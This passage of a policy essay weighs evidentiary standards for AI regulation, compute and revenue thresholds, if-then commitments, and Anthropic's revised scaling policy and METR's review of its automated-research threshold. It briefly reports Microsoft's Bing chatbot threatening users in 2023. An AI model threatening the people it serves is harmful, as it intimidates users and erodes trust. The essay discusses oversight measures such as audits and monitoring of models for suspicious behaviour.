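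In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued instead that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 that month.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers if the record could be used against them in court. A lack of past disasters can also be misleading, as it was before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on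 its tenth flight.

They add that industries have used demands for evidence to delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies promoted doubt about the harm their products caused and then said it was too soon to act. A former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped with the company's campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

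The history shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that Bommasani and his co-authors were doing so. Tobacco companies denied harm that had already killed many people. Nobody has comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe, so an honest researcher has more uncertainty to point out. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who wants more evidence as part of one campaign.

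The paper's most useful contribution is its distinction between substantive and process rules. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what food companies may sell. *Process* rules govern how developers do it, as nutrition labeling requirements do for food companies. A lack of information can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce that information. The paper lists 15 goals, including registering frontier models with the government, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. By its count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, although several American states have since passed transparency laws.

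Casper and colleagues also defend using compute thresholds for process rules. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. This answers the complaint that thresholds cover too many models, but a dangerous model can still fall below them. For a reporting rule, missing a model is usually no worse than having no rule, unless officials assume that an unregistered model is safe.

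One objection to disclosure is that it will lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators to go further. That is a good answer in principle, though companies may reasonably fear that a legislature will misread what they disclose. The two sides disagree less about policies than their argument over standards suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that they didn't say what regulators should do to bring these about. A permanent ban on superintelligence would commit governments as fully as any policy could, and neither position supports basing one mainly on a growth curve.

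### Who is making the claim

Many warnings about AI growth come from companies that sell AI. A company that says its technology will soon transform the world may attract investors and customers, even when it presents this as a warning. It may also gain from regulation through *regulatory capture*, in which the companies that a rule is supposed to restrain shape it to serve their own interests. For example, City Journal describes how compliance raises fixed costs and so protects established companies from start-ups. If a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10% for a company with $50 million.

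Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers, as SB 1047 would have done. But restrictions on who may build powerful AI would still favour the companies that already build it, which is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to nonproliferation.

The motive is less clear than the charge suggests, because the rules would also cost the leading companies money and limit what they can do. The rules Amodei has proposed would apply to Anthropic and would slow the leading companies more than those behind them. A leading company might still accept the rules if its rivals had to follow them too, and it might expect to influence the details.

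People with money in AI have also opposed early rules. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep existing rules until they understood the *marginal* risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of other computer systems. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who signed the article calling for a high evidentiary standard had industry positions that it didn't disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article later stated that some of its authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name those affiliations.

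There is a plausible financial motive both for warning about AI and for dismissing the warnings. Campaign groups and think tanks also have donors and reputations to consider. A reader who rejected every claim made by someone with a stake in the debate would have few left to consider, and rejecting only one side's claims on those grounds would be taking sides.

Testimony is less informative when the witness gains from giving it. Suppose a legislator thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. A disinterested expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the expert's warning should raise the legislator's estimate to 50%. An executive who gains from warning of it might do so 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. The executive's warning should still raise the estimate, but only to about 14%.

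This reasoning applies to claims that people have to take on trust. The speaker's motive matters much less when outsiders can check the data. Nguyen and Fithian, for example, could test METR's chart without knowing what METR hoped to find. Outsiders can't check METR's study of Anthropic in the same way, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence.

Accurate data can still mislead if a company publishes only the results that suit it, and a company that wants to look both powerful and responsible has some reason to be selective. Casper and colleagues make this criticism of voluntary transparency in general. Required disclosure would help whatever the company's interests are, because regulators would see the unflattering results as well as the impressive ones.

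## Rules that are tied to an expected trend

A law on frontier models has to cover models nobody has built yet. Legislators can't name these models, so they define them by criteria officials can check, such as training compute, the developer's revenue or the model's abilities. Each criterion involves a guess about how AI will develop.

### Compute thresholds

Under the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, set the threshold at 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 uses the same figure. At the recent growth rate of about 4.5-fold a year, training compute takes about 18 months to grow tenfold, which is the difference between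 the two thresholds.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why regulators liked compute as a basis for rules. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which officials can track. Scaling laws roughly predict what a run will produce, and a high threshold exempts small companies and users. Developers also know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, so a rule can apply before the model exists.

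Compute thresholds assume that dangerous models take a lot of compute to train and that models trained with a lot of compute are dangerous. If the first assumption is wrong, the rule does not cover some dangerous models, and if the second is wrong, it burdens some developers unnecessarily.

The assumption that more capable models take more training compute has become weaker. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training after pretraining, including training the model to reason. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Epoch AI expected this reversal to be temporary, because OpenAI was still acquiring much more compute.

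In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% in roughly the first nine months of 2025. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 10% to about 25% over the same period. Developers achieved these gains largely without larger training runs.

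SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning towards its threshold, but not the compute a reasoning model uses when it answers. Caputo thinks European officials would have to stretch the wording of the AI Act quite far to cover what makes reasoning models capable.

In early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs, Caputo suspected that scaling up pretraining was reaching its limits. That now looks too pessimistic. Rodriguez reports Toby Ord's argument that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors and was a large step forward. More compute still tends to make models more capable, but developers can also improve them in other ways. A compute threshold is therefore most likely to miss models that match last year's leading models at a fraction of the cost.

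As a partial remedy, the European Commission can decide that a model has "high impact capabilities" regardless of its training compute, and it must keep the criteria up to date. Caputo doubts that this will help much, because officials with limited time can monitor a handful of leading companies but not dozens, so they need a simple way to choose which models to examine.

### Revenue and measured capability

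SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that have passed the compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, and Illinois' SB 315 also applies its main duties to large developers. In Congress, the Frontier Act would base its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN.

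Revenue is easy to check, and better algorithms don't make a revenue threshold obsolete. A rule based on revenue can also cover everything a company builds, including models it never releases. But revenue measures sales, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product would fall below the threshold, as would a small company that gave away a powerful open-weight model.

A threshold based on measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about. But a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and a bad test can give the wrong result.

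| Threshold | If progress slows | If progress holds | If progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Covers more and more models that are hardly more dangerous than older ones, if compute keeps growing | Covers the frontier, but misses cheaper models that match earlier leaders | Misses dangerous models if the speedup comes from better algorithms |
| Revenue | Covers the same large companies whether or not they need it | Covers most leading companies, but misses well-funded ones with few sales | Covers the leaders' unreleased models, but misses a newcomer until it has customers |
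| Measured capability | May never apply, so it costs little beyond the testing | Applies roughly when legislators expected, if the tests work | Applies sooner without a new law, but perhaps after the danger has appeared |

The speedup METR found at Anthropic came without faster growth in training compute. Under the current laws, this makes no difference for a company as large as Anthropic, but it would for a smaller one that found similar improvements.

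Legislators can combine thresholds in different ways. California imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that exceed both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a developer avoids them by staying below either one. A law that applied to developers exceeding either threshold would leave fewer gaps but burden more companies that pose little danger.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a rule or promise that takes effect only when a stated capability or event is observed. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it without strong protection against misuse and theft. People who disagree about the trend can agree to this, because someone who expects AI to stall loses little by accepting a duty they expect never to apply.

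A capability trigger still requires some forecasting, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do 40-hour tasks, the company tests its models every three months, and the safeguards take six months to prepare. If a model reaches the trigger just after a test, the safeguards won't be ready for nine months. The trigger therefore has to be low enough that the model's time horizon can't grow from that level to 40 hours within nine months.

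| Doubling time | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 8.4 hours |
| 89 days | 4.7 hours |

Whoever sets the trigger still has to guess the growth rate, but only nine months ahead, which is much easier than guessing where AI will be in five years.

The best-known if-then commitments are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they might be, and each level required stronger safeguards than the last. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar frameworks, and California and New York later made such frameworks a legal requirement. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

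### How Anthropic rewrote its commitments

Anthropic had changed its promises before 2026. In its original 2023 policy, it committed to defining ASL-4, including early-warning tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the policy then in force described the ASL-4 capabilities only in general terms, without the warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked. It had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up document few people were likely to read.

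The February 2026 revision, version 3, went much further. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

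Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly, but argues that people had relied on the promises and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post, he calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

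Version 3 contains some useful procedures. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months and keep a public roadmap of its safety work. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, can veto major advances in capability. Version 3 also separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do.

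Karnofsky's argument is strongest for a company acting alone. If Anthropic stops and its rivals don't, the danger may arrive at nearly the same time from a less careful company. The same argument gives outsiders a reason not to rely on voluntary promises, since when its rivals are moving fast, a company has the most to lose by keeping a promise to stop. A law that bound every leading developer would avoid this problem, at least within one country, and the companies couldn't rewrite it. But legislators in 2023 would have had to choose thresholds that Anthropic itself later regarded as badly designed.

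### A test that the company marks itself

Even if nobody rewrites a commitment, it still depends on someone noticing that its condition has been met. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report addressed whether AI could automate the company's research. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because the sample was too small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

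METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither document applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR also warned that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could automate all of it, a possibility Anthropic's argument had missed.

Six months later, Anthropic said it had reached its threshold in that way. According to Zinner, the policy allows two ways of meeting it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, doesn't seem close to that. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years' worth of improvement in one year. It must be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely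 to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than double for models up to 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but called it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, quoted on thezvi, read METR's wider study of Anthropic up to October and thought the threshold had been crossed.

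METR's main benchmark estimate for that later period was 1.9, close enough to 2 that small choices in the analysis could decide the answer. Rodriguez reports Ord's objection that bigger training runs usually bring a one-off jump, and that without the jump to Mythos the pace had risen by a factor of only about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the benchmark scores. Readers therefore cannot check whether that evidence answers Ord's objection. Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

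On 9 November, Anthropic said in a document on Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the threshold had been met. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because only the first is about a single model. The policy applies if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling, so Anthropic can take account of models it has yet to build.

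Anthropic's if-then commitment took effect partly because of a forecast, although such commitments are supposed to make forecasts unnecessary. There is a good reason to allow this, because benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, and a company that waits for them may respond too late. But relying on a forecast also leaves more to the company's judgment. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

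Under version 3 of its policy, crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy calls for the company to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and do ambitious work on security and alignment. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications". Later that month, it announced a voluntary delay to its next model.

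Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who wasn't reading its investor filings could easily have missed it. A company about to sell shares is legally required to tell investors about important risks. In this case, the public seems to have learned more from that required disclosure than it had by then from the voluntary policy.

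### Rules that need little or no forecast

Some rules work much the same whether progress slows, holds or accelerates. Incident reporting is the simplest example. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and New York's law gives them 72 hours. Developers have little to report if AI stalls and nothing goes wrong, and officials will learn of any rise in incidents without having had to predict it.

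Outside audits address the problem of companies judging themselves. They work best when the auditor can choose what to examine and the company can't decide what the public sees. METR's study of Anthropic didn't meet the second condition. Mowshowitz passes on a suggestion that Congress should subpoena the company. Alternatively, the law could let auditors give the full evidence to a regulator in confidence, which would also keep the details from rivals.

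*Scheduled review* lets legislators start with an imperfect threshold and correct it later. SB 53 requires a state agency to consider each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, though the legislature would have to pass any change. Yearly review may be too slow. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and by October it had an update, which said the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

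An *expiry date* ends a rule unless legislators renew it. This keeps people from having to follow a rule long after the danger it addressed has passed or the forecast behind it has proved wrong. It also forces supporters to make their case again with better evidence. But a divided legislature may let a useful rule lapse because it can't agree on a replacement.

People who expect the trend to hold object that all of these may be too slow. Incident reports come after the incident, and the first serious one could be a catastrophe. METR published its review of the July models 113 days after the date they were assessed. If horizons double every four months, they nearly double in that time and grow eightfold between annual reviews. These delays will matter even more if Anthropic's models speed up the work on their successors.

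Faster procedures can partly address this problem. Auditors can work inside a company all year, as Amodei has proposed, and a review can begin when a measure such as the time horizon has doubled rather than on a fixed date. Neither procedure lets anyone stop a dangerous model before it causes an incident. The commerce secretary could do so under the Frontier Act, perhaps in days rather than years. But to act before any harm had occurred, the secretary would have to predict what the model was about to do, and a court might ask for evidence supporting that prediction.
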